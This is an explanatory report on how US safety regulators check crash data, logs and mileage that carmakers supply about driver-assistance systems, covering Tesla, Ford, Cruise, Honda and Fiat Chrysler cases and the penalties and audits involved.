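Tesla's request for more time shows how its search method could miss relevant complaints. According to NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026), the company searched its records for words that people might use to describe a traffic violation, then had staff read the results. The search would miss complaints that described a violation in unexpected words, and a tired reader might reject a relevant one. In January 2026, staff had 8,313 records left and could read about 300 a day. Tesla expected to prepare detailed data for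 only about ten incidents a week. It was also answering two other large requests and told NHTSA that the workload affected the quality of its responses, so honest mistakes are a real possibility.

In the visibility case, NHTSA has also had to consider Tesla's assessment of its own software update. Tesla began developing the update in June 2024 to help FSD recognize when its cameras could not see properly. Tesla's analysis found that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. This is a weak defense, since it implies that the update would not have helped in the other six. When NHTSA upgraded the case in March 2026, it still did not know when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had it. The investigation now covers about 3.2 million vehicles.

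NHTSA's next request, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), was far more demanding. It calls for monthly mileage in each driving mode, logs and video from each relevant crash, and drafts and internal messages about the design. One item concerns "Radar Saves Us", a document Tesla had supplied earlier, which NHTSA considers particularly relevant to the limits of a camera-only system. Tesla must also provide randomly selected examples from its software's training data, so that NHTSA does not see only examples that Tesla has picked.

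NHTSA also asked about changes Tesla had made since April 2023 to reduce unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes had made the software more likely to miss real hazards. Software that brakes less readily for shadows may also brake less readily for a vehicle hidden by glare. If Tesla's changes had that effect, the same changes behind some of the improvement that owners noticed in one investigation could have contributed to the crashes in another.

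## How does the NTSB use data that only the manufacturer can supply?

The NTSB depends on manufacturers for many of the same logs as NHTSA, and it also makes the manufacturer part of the investigation. Because the NTSB studies one crash at a time, it can usually compare the logs with wreckage, video or phone records, which reduces the risk of relying on the manufacturer. These comparisons work well for checking a car's speed and path but are less useful for checking what a driver-assistance system was doing, because often only the manufacturer can decode that part of the record.

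### The party system

When the NTSB investigates a crash, it can invite companies and public bodies to take part as "parties". It chooses organizations that had staff or products involved in the crash and can provide technical expertise. A party may not send lawyers or anyone who represents insurers or people claiming damages. It must follow the lead investigator's directions and may not release information about the investigation without permission.

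Parties to an investigation help collect the evidence, explain it and check the facts for errors. They can also propose findings. But NTSB staff write the analysis without them, and board members vote on the probable cause.

The NTSB has only about 400 employees to cover aviation, railroads, shipping, pipelines and highways, so it can't keep an expert on every carmaker's software. A manufacturer's engineers know what each variable in a log means, and if they find a fault, they can start fixing it before the NTSB publishes anything.

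One objection to the party system is that the manufacturer may be facing lawsuits over the same crash, while the victims' families can't be parties. In the late 1990s the NTSB asked RAND, a research institute, to examine its aviation investigations. RAND's report, *Safety in the Skies*, concluded that the prospect of litigation gave parties a conflict of interest that could make the process unreliable, especially in complex accidents. It recommended that the NTSB rely more on independent experts, such as those at universities and government laboratories. The NTSB rewrote its investigation rules in 2017 but kept the party system.

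RAND's criticism applies at least as strongly to car crashes. The parties to an airline crash investigation may include the airline, the aircraft's manufacturer and the pilots' union, which have the knowledge and the motive to challenge one another. When a Ford using BlueCruise crashed in San Antonio in 2024, the NTSB named two parties, Ford and the city's police department. The police had no reason to protect Ford, but they were poorly placed to tell whether its engineers had misread a log.

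### Williston: a log that only Tesla could read

The NTSB learned what had happened at Williston when NHTSA opened a defect investigation in June 2016, more than seven weeks after the crash. The car had no event data recorder, and no rule required one. But a memory card in the car stored data on steering, speed, pedals and Autopilot, normally for the car's whole life.

No commercial tool could read the card, so the NTSB relied on Tesla to retrieve and interpret the data with its own software. Tesla supplied 53 variables and 42 types of error message, covering the 42 hours before the crash. Someone had to choose which variables and hours to extract, and investigators could not examine the rest without Tesla's software. They also recovered camera images from the card, but these came from an earlier, unrelated event.

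Some of the log's contents could be compared with other evidence, as the table shows.

| Tesla's data | Other evidence |
|---|---|
| The driver wore his seat belt | The belt was still latched, and rescuers had cut it |
| Nobody braked | The road had no tire marks from before the impact, and the brakes worked when investigators tested them |
| The car started downhill about 9.7 seconds before the impact | The road slopes down toward the intersection, and a witness saw the car come over the crest |
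| The airbags opened 8.4 seconds after the car hit the trailer | The car had gone on to hit a utility pole hard enough to break it |
| Autopilot was on for 37 of the trip's 41 minutes | None |
| The car detected the driver's hands on the wheel for 25 seconds in total while Autopilot was on | None |

The matches are good evidence that the log belonged to this crash and that its timing was roughly right, but none is conclusive. For example, cars with antilock brakes can stop hard without leaving obvious marks.

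Phone records showed no calls or texts near the time of the crash, but the driver's phone and one of his laptops were too damaged for a conclusive examination. The driver's sister said she received a text from him at 4:03 p.m., about eight minutes into the trip according to the log. Investigators never established which device had sent it.

No independent evidence supports the last two rows of the table, which matter most for judging Autopilot. The NTSB concluded that Autopilot's design allowed the driver to disengage from driving for long periods, which contributed to the crash. That finding reflects badly on Tesla, so the company had little reason to invent the long periods without hands on the wheel. It had more reason to want investigators to see the seven visual warnings in the same log.

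However, the conclusion about the design could be partly checked without this log. Above 45 mph, the software allowed one to five minutes of hands-off driving before the first warning. Anyone with another Tesla running the same version could have tested that.

### Mountain View: what the log showed and what Tesla told the public

Walter Huang's Model X, which hit a highway barrier in Mountain View, California, in March 2018, had an event data recorder and a memory card like the one found at Williston. The NTSB used the card's data to reconstruct the last ten seconds. About 5.9 seconds before the crash, Autosteer turned the car left, out of its lane and into the paved triangle between the highway and an exit. Two seconds later, the cruise control no longer detected a vehicle ahead and began accelerating from 62 mph toward the 75 mph that Huang had set. The car hit the barrier at about 71 mph.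 Huang did not brake or steer away, and the car detected no hands on the wheel in the last six seconds.

Video from another car's dashcam, over which Tesla had no control, shows a sedan ahead of the Tesla continuing in the highway lane while the Tesla moves through the triangle. This is consistent with the explanation drawn from the log for why the Tesla sped up. The recorder in an Audi that hit the Tesla afterward showed that the Audi's driver had braked from 63 mph to 16 mph in about three seconds, which helps establish what happened in the later collisions but not what Autopilot did. The available tools could not read data from the third car, a 2010 Mazda, because it was too old.

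The log couldn't show why Huang did nothing. The NTSB concluded from evidence on his phone that a game had probably distracted him. It gave the probable cause as Autopilot steering the car out of its lane, together with Huang's distraction and overreliance on the system. It also found that Tesla's weak monitoring of drivers had contributed to the crash.

Tesla had given the public a different impression in a blog post a week after the crash. It wrote that Huang had received warnings earlier in the drive, that the car had not detected his hands for six seconds, and that he had a clear view of the barrier for about five seconds. The six-second figure matches the log, but Tesla left out that Autosteer had steered the car toward the barrier at the start of those six seconds. Because Tesla could choose which parts of the log to publish, it could create a misleading impression without altering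 the data.

In April Tesla went further and said the crash could have happened only if Huang was not paying attention. On April 12 the NTSB announced that it had revoked Tesla's party status because the company had released information before investigators had verified it. The agency said incomplete releases encourage speculation about the cause.

Tesla said it had withdrawn from the agreement two days earlier. It said that the NTSB had told it to stay silent for the 12 to 24 months an investigation takes, and that it needed to correct misleading claims about Autopilot. Tesla also accused the NTSB of caring more about headlines than safety.

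Tesla had some reason to complain, since lawyers for Huang's family could give interviews while a party to the investigation could not. But a party can also see evidence that the family and the public can't. If it can publish only the favorable parts, others can't tell what is missing. The outcome of the investigation supports the NTSB's position, because after considering the full sequence of events, the NTSB listed Autopilot's steering first in the probable cause.

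Tesla still had to provide data after losing party status, and it remained a party to two other NTSB investigations. The NTSB can subpoena evidence but doesn't always get it. In the San Antonio case, investigators sent Google several subpoenas for records of an internet phone number linked to the Ford driver's second phone. Two years after the crash, Google had provided nothing, according to NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026).

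### What a commercial tool changes

A carmaker that installs an event data recorder must ensure that a tool for reading it is commercially available, as Electronic Design explains. In San Antonio, the police removed the Ford's airbag module, which contains the recorder, and read the data themselves. They learned that the car was traveling at 74.7 mph, the driver was wearing his seat belt, and nobody had braked, accelerated or swerved in the last five seconds.

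Ford did not have to extract or interpret any of this. With a common tool, the police, the NTSB and an expert working for the victim's family can each read the same module and compare their results. They still have to trust that the recorder measured correctly, since the manufacturer designed it. But a company that wanted to mislead them would have to plan the deception before the crash, and would risk other crashes exposing it.

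Recorder data can also help correct a mistaken early account of a crash. After a Tesla crashed and burned in Spring, Texas, in April 2021, a local official said nobody had been in the driver's seat. The NTSB (2021) combined data from the event data recorder with a forensic examination of the bent steering wheel and found that both front seats had been occupied.

The required data do not include whether a Level 2 system was on. To find that out, the NTSB needed data from two other modules in the San Antonio Ford, and Ford had to decrypt both. One module came from the driver-monitoring system, and reading it took a tool that isn't sold commercially and help from that system's supplier. Its data showed that the driver, who had told Ford he was "definitely paying attention", had looked at the road for about one second of the last five and mostly at the screen in the center of the dashboard.

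The other module, which should have held BlueCruise's data and images from the forward camera, contained nothing about the crash. Ford suggested that the car might have lost electrical power before it could save them. But police body-camera footage showed the Ford's hazard lights flashing afterward, so it still had some power. The NTSB could not determine why the recording had failed. Ford could still be right, since a brief interruption or damage to one circuit could have stopped the module while the lights kept working. Even so, the footage shows how a camera outside the manufacturer's control can cast doubt on an explanation that investigators might otherwise have accepted.

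Eight days later, a Ford of the same model was in a crash that killed two people in Philadelphia. Its BlueCruise module did record data, but only for the last two seconds before impact. The NTSB concluded that without Ford's help, neither its investigators nor the police could have determined whether BlueCruise was on in either crash.

### Nine years of recommendations

After Williston, the NTSB made three recommendations about data. It asked the Department of Transportation, which oversees NHTSA, to define the data that investigators need to understand an automated system's part in a crash. It asked NHTSA to require new cars to record that data and to ensure that NTSB and NHTSA investigators could easily get it. It also asked NHTSA to set a standard reporting format and require manufacturers to report crashes, other incidents and the miles driven with their systems on.

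By 2020 the department had still not answered the first request. NHTSA's early replies to the other two had satisfied the NTSB, but little action had followed. In its Mountain View report, the NTSB changed the status of all three to "Open—Unacceptable Response".

NHTSA's 2021 Standing General Order required some of the crash reporting that the NTSB wanted, but not mileage. Its 2024 rule on event data recorders required a longer and more detailed record but added no data about automation. That fall, NHTSA's regulatory agenda included a plan to consider adding data on Level 2 systems, but the agency dropped the plan in 2025.

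The European Union has moved faster. According to the NTSB, it has required all new passenger cars to record the status of their safety and accident-avoidance systems since July 2024. The rule doesn't mention Level 2 systems by name, but it covers the adaptive cruise control and automatic steering that make them up. American manufacturers that sell cars in Europe therefore can't easily argue that such recording is impractical.

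In March 2026 the NTSB closed its three earlier recommendations as "Unacceptable Action/Superseded" and replaced them with two new ones. In a letter to NHTSA on April 14, the NTSB (2026) called for new cars with Level 2 systems to automatically notify their manufacturer of any crash that the Standing General Order covers. It also called for the cars' event data recorders to store whether the system was available and engaged, what alerts the driver received and whether anything had failed. Because the recorder requirement would change the existing rule for event data recorders, investigators should be able to read the new data with a commercial tool.

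The case for automatic notification rests partly on the gap in how many crashes companies report. From July 2021 to December 2025, Tesla filed 2,439 reports, about 85 percent of the total, while Ford filed 35. Tesla learned of 83 percent of the crashes it reported through telematics. The NTSB acknowledged that differences between the systems may explain some of the gap, but it thought the gap was too large for them to explain all of it.

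The new recommendations leave out the number of miles driven with the system on, which the NTSB asked for in 2017. Even if NHTSA adopted both, it would still have no routine mileage data.

The NTSB asked for a reply within 90 days but can't require NHTSA to act. In May, about a month after the letter, NHTSA decided to seek renewal of the Standing General Order without changes.

### Katy: confirming Tesla's account

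The NTSB's preliminary findings on the crash into a house in Katy, Texas, published on July 15, 2026, support the account that Tesla's Ashok Elluswamy had given on X. According to the NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), data recovered from the car indicate that the driver engaged FSD, then overrode it by fully pressing the accelerator. The car crashed at more than 70 mph on a street with a 30 mph limit.

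Security cameras recorded the car's path. The street ends at an intersection where drivers have to turn right, but the Tesla went straight, left the road and hit the house. The footage is independent evidence of the route, and investigators may also be able to use it to check the speed. The NTSB did something similar after a Tesla hit a truck in Delray Beach, Florida, in 2019, when it used the car's own camera footage to calculate that the truck had been moving at 11 mph (NTSB, *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*).

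No camera outside the car could show how far the driver pressed the pedal. The NTSB did not specify in its preliminary findings which device stored the pedal data or who decoded them. Event data recorders normally store the position of the accelerator or throttle. If the Tesla's recorder has it, investigators can use a commercial tool to check the most important part of Tesla's account. They would probably still need Tesla's logs to establish that FSD was on and when the override began.

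The finding doesn't settle the cause, because pedal data can't show whether the driver meant to accelerate, mistook one pedal for the other or was reacting to something FSD had done. Condon (2026), in *Runaway Tesla that crashed into a grandmother’s living room*, reported that the finding suggested the self-driving software was not to blame. That is a reasonable reading only of what made the car go so fast.

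Tesla and the Harris County Sheriff's Office are parties to the investigation. The family of Martha Avila, the woman killed in the house, has sued Tesla. The driver has even more at stake. Police arrested him for manslaughter on July 1, and he had not entered a plea by mid-July, according to ABC News' *Driver in deadly Tesla crash pressed accelerator to 100% before hitting house* (2026). The NTSB's final report was due 12 to 24 months after it opened the investigation, according to Bloomberg News' *NTSB Opens Probe Into Fatal Tesla Crash in Texas*, which means between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

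### Why a crash is easier to check than a crash rate

The Mountain View log would have been hard to falsify convincingly because there were several independent records of the same few seconds. A false log would have had to agree with a stranger's dashcam, the position of the wreck and the car's event data recorder, and anyone falsifying it would not have known what other evidence might turn up.

Investigators can't check a fleet's mileage against wreckage or witnesses. If Tesla reported that its customers had driven a billion miles with FSD on when the true figure was 800 million, the crash rate would look 20 percent lower than it was, even if investigators examined every reported crash perfectly.

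The NTSB's investigations can't supply the missing figures. The NTSB chooses crashes it might learn from, and it was interested in Williston and Mountain View because Autopilot was on. It also doesn't examine cases where Autopilot prevented a crash, since these usually leave nothing to investigate.

But a single crash can reveal a weakness in every car with the same design. In the Williston and Mountain View crashes, the NTSB found that measuring force on the steering wheel, the method all the cars used, was a poor way to tell whether a driver was paying attention. In 2020 the NTSB criticized NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation for failing to examine Autopilot's driver monitoring thoroughly, and recommended that NHTSA evaluate whether Autopilot's limits and drivers' misuse of it posed an unreasonable risk. NHTSA opened its main Autopilot investigation the following year. Tesla recalled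 the cars over weak driver controls more than six years after the NTSB's Williston report.

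## Have manufacturers withheld, delayed or misreported crash data?

Manufacturers have several times given NHTSA late or incomplete information about crashes and injuries, and one company has admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation. No court or regulator is known to have found that a manufacturer invented fleet data about a driver-assistance system, such as mileage or crash counts.

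The table sorts the main cases by what has been established. "Proven deception" means a company has admitted giving false information to influence an investigation, or a court has found that it did. "Proven failure to report" means a company broke a reporting duty, whatever the reason.

| Company | What went wrong | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise | Left the dragging of a pedestrian out of its crash reports in 2023 | Proven deception |
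| Honda | Did not report 1,729 claims of death or injury | Proven failure to report |
| Fiat Chrysler | Under-reported claims of death and injury for years | Proven failure to report |
| Tesla (audit query) | Filed 123 crash reports that NHTSA flagged as late | Unresolved |
| Tesla (*Benavides* lawsuit) | Said it could not find crash data that it had | Unresolved: Tesla admits the failure but denies hiding the data |

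### Tesla's late crash reports

NHTSA opened audit query AQ25002 on August 19, 2025, after its staff reviewed the reports Tesla filed under the Standing General Order. No owner's complaint prompted the case, according to NHTSA's *Opening Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2025). NHTSA's *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements* (2025) lists 123 reports that Tesla filed several months or more after the crashes. That is about 5 percent of the 2,439 reports Tesla filed between July 2021 and December 2025.

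NHTSA could spot the delays by comparing the date of each crash with the date of the report. This check is easy and needs no outside evidence, but it only works for crashes that the company eventually reports.

Tesla filed many of the late reports in a single batch and the others on a rolling basis. It told NHTSA that the delays were caused by a fault in its data collection, which it said it had since fixed. The batch is consistent with staff finding a fault and clearing the backlog. The rolling reports are harder to attribute to a single fault, although Tesla may have had several, or may have needed time to work through old data. Tesla did not respond to PBS's request for comment.

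Tesla can report a crash long after it happened without breaking the rules, because the deadline runs from the day the company receives notice. If a faulty part in the car never transmitted the crash data, Tesla may have had no notice until somebody complained. If the data reached Tesla's servers but its software failed to flag the crash, Tesla had the information, but perhaps no employee knew. Tesla has no good excuse if an employee did know and the company still filed nothing for months.

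NHTSA's questions seem designed to tell these possibilities apart. In *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), sent on September 25, the agency asked when Tesla first received notice of each crash and why the report took so long. For some of the late reports, Tesla had given "Internal Data Process Review" as the source of its information. NHTSA asked what employees had done in these reviews to find the crashes, and when an employee first learned of each crash.

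The agency also asked for a list of every outage since August 2021 affecting Tesla's databases or the flow of telematics. It had preliminary information that communication problems with modules in some cars might have delayed the reports. NHTSA limited this question to parts that were not working as designed, and excluded damage from the crash itself. Tesla had to name the affected reports so NHTSA could check whether the faults matched the dates of the crashes reported late. Any delay not explained by an outage or faulty module would need another explanation.

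### Crashes that Tesla may never have reported

The September letter also contained a more serious allegation, from a source NHTSA did not name, that customers had told Tesla about crashes on Autopilot or FSD that the company might not have reported at all. NHTSA told Tesla to list every reportable crash since August 2021 that it had learned of through complaints, warranty claims or similar channels but had left out of its reports. For each one, Tesla had to give the car's identification number and the owner's contact details, which would have let investigators question the owner directly.

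NHTSA replaced the letter on October 10 and dropped the demand for this list. In the revised letter, *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), the agency instead asked how Tesla handles complaints and lawsuits, especially when telematics do not support the customer's account. It did not explain the change. A description of a process is much less useful than a list of crashes for finding out whether customers' reports went missing, because a company can have a sound procedure and not follow it.

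The question about telematics matters because the Order requires a company to report a crash even if it disputes the allegation. Suppose an owner says FSD was on and Tesla's logs show it was off. Tesla may be right, but if it leaves the crash out, it is using its own logs to decide which crashes NHTSA sees, and NHTSA cannot check its judgment.

In the October letter, NHTSA also asked Tesla to explain why it had not reported a crash described in *The Independent* on September 8, in which four people died and which Tesla blamed on a drunk driver. Tesla could have a lawful reason, such as the crash not meeting the Order's criteria. The question shows that the agency was comparing news stories with Tesla's filings, which can reveal missing reports as well as late ones.

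NHTSA had also learned that some of the data sources Tesla used to find reportable crashes had not been identifying them as intended. Tesla had begun processing the older data for missed crashes, and the agency asked whether Tesla had finished and whether any other source might still be incomplete. These failures support Tesla's account of a technical fault for at least some of the reports. They also mean Tesla already held data on crashes it had not identified, so clean telematics records alone would not have made its reports complete.

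Tesla sent what it called an initial response on November 21, 2025. Its lawyer asked NHTSA to keep the marked material secret "in perpetuity" (*Request for Confidential Treatment*, 2025). The lawyer argued that the answers would show competitors how Tesla's cars transmit data and how the company finds and investigates incidents. The lawyer also said that people could use the material to "smear Tesla's brand" and that vehicle identification numbers in it might identify owners.

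The concern about owners is reasonable, but NHTSA could protect them by blacking out the numbers. An outsider would need to know how Tesla finds incidents to judge whether its crash reports are complete. NHTSA appears not to have published Tesla's substantive answers, closed the case or imposed a penalty. The late filing is well documented, but the reason for it and whether Tesla breached the Order remain unresolved.

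### Did the delays matter?

On November 28, 2023, a Tesla using FSD was in a fatal crash that later became part of NHTSA's investigation of FSD in poor visibility. According to NHTSA, Tesla reported the crash about seven months later, on June 27, 2024, and the next day began developing an update to the system that detects degraded visibility. The agency opened its investigation that October, less than four months after the report.

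An earlier report might have brought the investigation forward, but NHTSA started with four crashes, and one might not have been enough. NHTSA has not published when Tesla had notice of the fatal crash, so the seven months are not necessarily a breach. Another NHTSA document gives firmer evidence that delays affected the agency's defect work, because report 13781-7181 appears both on the list of late reports and among the seven Order reports in the visibility case.

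In July 2026 NHTSA asked Tesla to identify all similar FSD crashes and give the Order report number for each, "if any". Investigators could then check the crashes without a number, though not all would be violations, because the request also covered minor property damage.

A delay is not always misconduct. In February 2026, one day after Tesla asked for an extension, NHTSA gave it more time to answer part of the agency's request about FSD traffic violations. NHTSA knew what was outstanding and when to expect it, but it might not know that a crash report is missing if the manufacturer never files one.

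### Redacted is not the same as unreported

Tesla sends NHTSA descriptions of its crashes but has almost all of them blacked out in the public files. *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (Lambert, 2026) reports that 99.9 percent of Tesla's descriptions are redacted, while GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact practically none. Tesla also has the software version blacked out, along with whether the road was within the system's approved operating area.

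The redactions stop outsiders from checking whether Tesla described a crash fairly, but they are not a failure to report, because the agency still receives the information. Lambert and colleagues at Electrek, a news site about electric vehicles, try to get around the redactions by matching the remaining details with local news. They convert the time of the crash to local time, compare it with the time police gave, and confirm the city, vehicle and fatal outcome.

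The method can show that Autopilot or FSD was involved in a crash that the press covered as an ordinary accident. It could also reveal a false date or location. But it works best for fatal crashes, which reporters usually cover, and it cannot recover Tesla's blacked-out description.

### Cruise and the missing 20 feet

In the clearest case of deception, Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that operated driverless taxis, filed its crash report on time. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet while she was trapped underneath.

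Cruise reported the crash to NHTSA the next day, as the Order required, but did not mention the dragging in that report or in its follow-up. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed regulators on October 3.

Cruise staff had planned to show officials the full video during the briefings. According to Quinn Emanuel, connection problems interfered with playback, and staff did not describe the dragging aloud. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it saw only the video up to the car's first stop and learned of the later movement from another government agency. It then obtained the full recording and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24.

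The omission came to light because officials talked to one another and had footage from Cruise's own car to check. Regulators can detect a company's misleading summary if they also get the data behind it.

In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million and to report more about its operations, including how far its vehicles drove. That November it admitted to the Justice Department that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation. It paid a $500,000 criminal fine under a deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors postpone a criminal case and drop it if the company keeps to the terms.

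The classification as proven deception rests on Cruise's admission about the written report, which its staff had time to get right. A company may accept a settlement to avoid the cost and risk of a trial, but the admission was against Cruise's interest. Quinn Emanuel had been more lenient, blaming poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators, and concluding that the evidence did not establish that Cruise had set out to deceive officials in the briefings.

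The Cruise taxi in this crash was driverless, not a Level 2 car, but the case is still relevant to driver assistance because companies report Level 2 crashes under the same Order and also write their own descriptions of them. If Tesla had left an important detail out of the descriptions that NHTSA used in its Autopilot investigation, comparing crash dates with filing dates or counting the reports would not have revealed it.

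The driver is usually another witness to a Level 2 crash and can contradict the manufacturer's account. But the driver may have been looking away, may have died, or may have their own reasons to blame the software.

### Honda and Fiat Chrysler

Honda failed to report many more cases, though no one has shown that its failure was as deliberate. Between July 2003 and June 2014, it left 1,729 claims of death or injury out of its early warning reports, an average of about 39 a quarter.

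Honda attributed the omissions to several mistakes. Employees left a date field blank, which caused the company's computer system to skip the claim. Honda had also programmed the system incorrectly and read the legal definition of a written notice too narrowly. Because these mistakes were built into a routine, they could continue for years without anyone deciding to conceal a particular death or omit a particular claim.

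That doesn't excuse Honda, which by its own account had noticed signs of trouble years before it corrected the reports. The problem became public in 2014, when Honda was already under scrutiny over exploding air bags made by its supplier Takata. The Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, accused Honda of failing to report deaths and injuries linked to the air bags. NHTSA ordered Honda to explain, and an outside audit commissioned by the company produced the full count.

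In January 2015 Honda agreed to pay $70 million, half for failing to report death and injury claims and half for failing to report warranty claims and similar records.

Fiat Chrysler agreed to pay another $70 million that December after finding that it had under-reported claims of death and injury for years. The company had investigated because NHTSA noticed an apparent discrepancy in its early warning data while supervising it more closely after a settlement over badly handled recalls. The agency said the preliminary evidence pointed to problems in how the company gathered and reported its data.

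The errors in both cases are similar to those NHTSA is now asking Tesla about, although neither case concerned driver assistance. In each case, software or a procedure determined which events were reported to the agency, and the company's understanding of "notice" affected the count. Honda's experience also shows why a manufacturer's honest belief that its reports are complete is weak evidence that they are. NHTSA received Honda's reports every quarter but did not discover the full shortfall from them.

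### *Benavides v. Tesla*

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S on Autopilot near Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and reached for it. The car ran through a T-intersection where the road ended and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the Tahoe, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. McGee had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's cruise control.

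Evidence at the trial showed that the Model S sent Tesla a package of crash data, including video and vehicle logs, within minutes. The car then deleted its own copy. A Florida Highway Patrol investigator later took the car's computer to a Tesla service center, where a technician told him the data were corrupted. After Benavides's family and Angulo sued, Tesla told them for years that it could not find the package.

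The plaintiffs' experts eventually examined a copy of the memory from the car's Autopilot computer. *The Washington Post* reported in August 2025 that a hacker known as greentheonly had recovered the missing data from that copy in 2024. The recovered data showed that the car had sent the package to Tesla, and the company then found it on its servers.

Tesla's lawyers said that the company had handled the data clumsily but had not hidden them. They also argued that the data helped Tesla by confirming that McGee had his foot on the accelerator. This is a reasonable argument that Tesla had no motive to hide the data, but it is not conclusive, because the plaintiffs used the same data to argue that the car had detected the obstacles ahead and had not warned McGee in time.

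In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33 percent responsible for the crash. The jury set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against the company. Tesla said that the verdict was wrong, that McGee alone was at fault and that it would appeal. Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026.

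The verdict concerned the design of Autopilot and Tesla's warnings about it. The jurors heard how the data had surfaced but did not have to decide whether Tesla had concealed them, so it would be wrong to cite the $243 million as a punishment for hiding evidence. Tesla failed to produce data it had, but it has not been established whether it did so deliberately.

The crash also happened two years before the Standing General Order, so Tesla was not violating it. The case matters to NHTSA because it shows that a manufacturer may say it has no data when the data are on its own servers. The plaintiffs could prove that Tesla had the data because they had access to the car's computer, a skilled person to read it, and enough money at stake to keep looking for years. NHTSA would struggle to do the same for hundreds of crashes.

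### How much the known cases can tell us

The cases show that manufacturers have omitted and delayed crash data, which distorts a comparison when more data is missing from one side than the other. Suppose Tesla had about 1,220 reportable crashes in each of two periods, and all 123 late reports were missing from the second. The crash count would appear to fall by about 10 percent even though the actual number had not changed. Crashes that Tesla never reported could add to the error.

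Critics of Tesla's safety statistics do not generally accuse the company of making up its crash or mileage figures. In the letter published by Senator Markey's office, the senators suggest that Tesla may have deliberately chosen a misleading comparison, but do not allege that it fabricated data.

Car companies and their suppliers have given regulators or customers false technical data in other areas. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognize official emissions tests and pollute less during them, and pleaded guilty in the US in 2017. Takata pleaded guilty the same year to giving carmakers false test data about its air bag inflators. These cases show that large companies will sometimes risk fraud, but they are not evidence that any manufacturer has falsified data about driver assistance.

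The lack of a known case of false Level 2 mileage reporting is not good evidence that it has never happened. Researchers caught Volkswagen by measuring its cars' emissions on ordinary roads. Outsiders have no comparable way to check Level 2 mileage, so false mileage would be harder to expose.

For the same reason, one can't calculate a rate of misconduct from the five cases. The number of known cases depends on how often companies misreport and how often someone catches them. Five known cases imply about ten in total if investigators catch half of them, but about 100 if they catch one in 20. Nobody knows what share they catch, and it probably differs between a late report, which is itself evidence of the delay, and a crash that a company leaves out entirely.

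The cases are also weak evidence of which manufacturers are most honest. Two of the five involve Tesla, but Tesla also files most of the Level 2 crash reports, so investigators have more to check. A company that rarely learns of its customers' crashes will seldom file a late report and will have few records for a court to find.

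## Which checks would catch fraud, and which would catch error?

Repeating NHTSA's arithmetic exposed its 2017 mistake, but if Tesla had supplied false mileage, repeating the arithmetic would have produced the same false result. To find false or missing records, investigators need another record that the manufacturer doesn't control, or an insider willing to talk. NHTSA can legally demand a great deal of evidence, but government auditors have found that for years it hardly verified what manufacturers sent.

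### Penalties for wrong or missing answers

A manufacturer that answers an information request late, incompletely or inaccurately faces the same civil penalties as one that breaks the Standing General Order. The maximum is $27,874 per violation per day, and about $139.4 million for a related series of violations. In its September 2025 letter to Tesla about late crash reports, NHTSA also set rules that make answers easier to check. Tesla had to give the source of each answer and the date it last gathered the information, and it normally could not redact documents it gave the agency. For any document it withheld as legally privileged, it had to list the subject, author and recipients.

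The maximum penalty equals about 5,000 daily penalties. If NHTSA treated the 123 late reports as separate violations in one series, Tesla would reach the maximum once the reports were an average of 41 days overdue, and further delay would not increase the penalty. Deterrence also depends on the chance of getting caught. If a company thinks that chance is 5 percent, its expected penalty is at most $7 million, which is small for a carmaker with tens of billions of dollars in annual revenue.

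Lying to the agency can also be a crime. Under section 1001 of the federal criminal code, someone who knowingly and willfully makes a materially false statement to the government can go to prison for up to five years. The maximum is 15 years if the person did so in reporting to NHTSA and specifically intended to mislead it about a defect that had killed or seriously injured someone. The longer sentence doesn't apply to people who correct the report within a reasonable time and didn't know that the violation would lead to an accident that killed or seriously injured someone.

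Prosecutors have also used other laws. Cruise admitted to filing a false report to influence a federal investigation. Toyota forfeited $1.2 billion for intentionally concealing vehicle defects from NHTSA, according to the Transportation Department's Office of Inspector General, which took part in the criminal investigation.

A prosecutor generally has to prove that somebody knew the truth, so criminal law does little about a company whose software misses crashes without anyone noticing. Civil penalties still apply, which gives the company a reason to test its software.

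### What auditors found at NHTSA

The Department of Transportation's inspector general looked into NHTSA's handling of safety data after General Motors recalled 8.7 million vehicles over an ignition switch linked to more than 110 deaths. *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts* (2015) reported that NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation did not verify whether manufacturers' early warning reports were complete and accurate. The office's director told auditors that it relied on the "honor system". NHTSA had the authority to inspect manufacturers' records for compliance with the reporting rules, but officials said the agency had never used that authority.

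ODI could also ask a company for the documents behind its totals. It made an average of 23 such requests a year from 2006 to 2009, but four a year from 2010 to 2014. Staff blamed the drop on their growing workload.

ODI staff told the auditors that manufacturers routinely put incidents in the wrong category. Some avoided the word "fire" and wrote phrases such as "strange odor" instead, which sounds like concealment. Many wrong categories could be innocent, though, because the rules provided only 24 codes for vehicles that may have more than 15,000 components. A company could reasonably file a faulty air bag part inside a seat under air bags, seats or the electrical system. ODI did not give companies detailed guidance on choosing codes, so it could not easily tell evasion from a difference of interpretation.

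The office was also slow to act on its own suspicions. Two employees called a manufacturer about inconsistencies in its reports in late 2011 or early 2012, more than two years before the company disclosed about 1,700 claims of death and injury that it had not reported. (The auditors do not name the company, but the details match Honda.) In November 2004 ODI discovered that a large maker of recreational vehicles was not filing required reports, but ODI took no action until September 2014.

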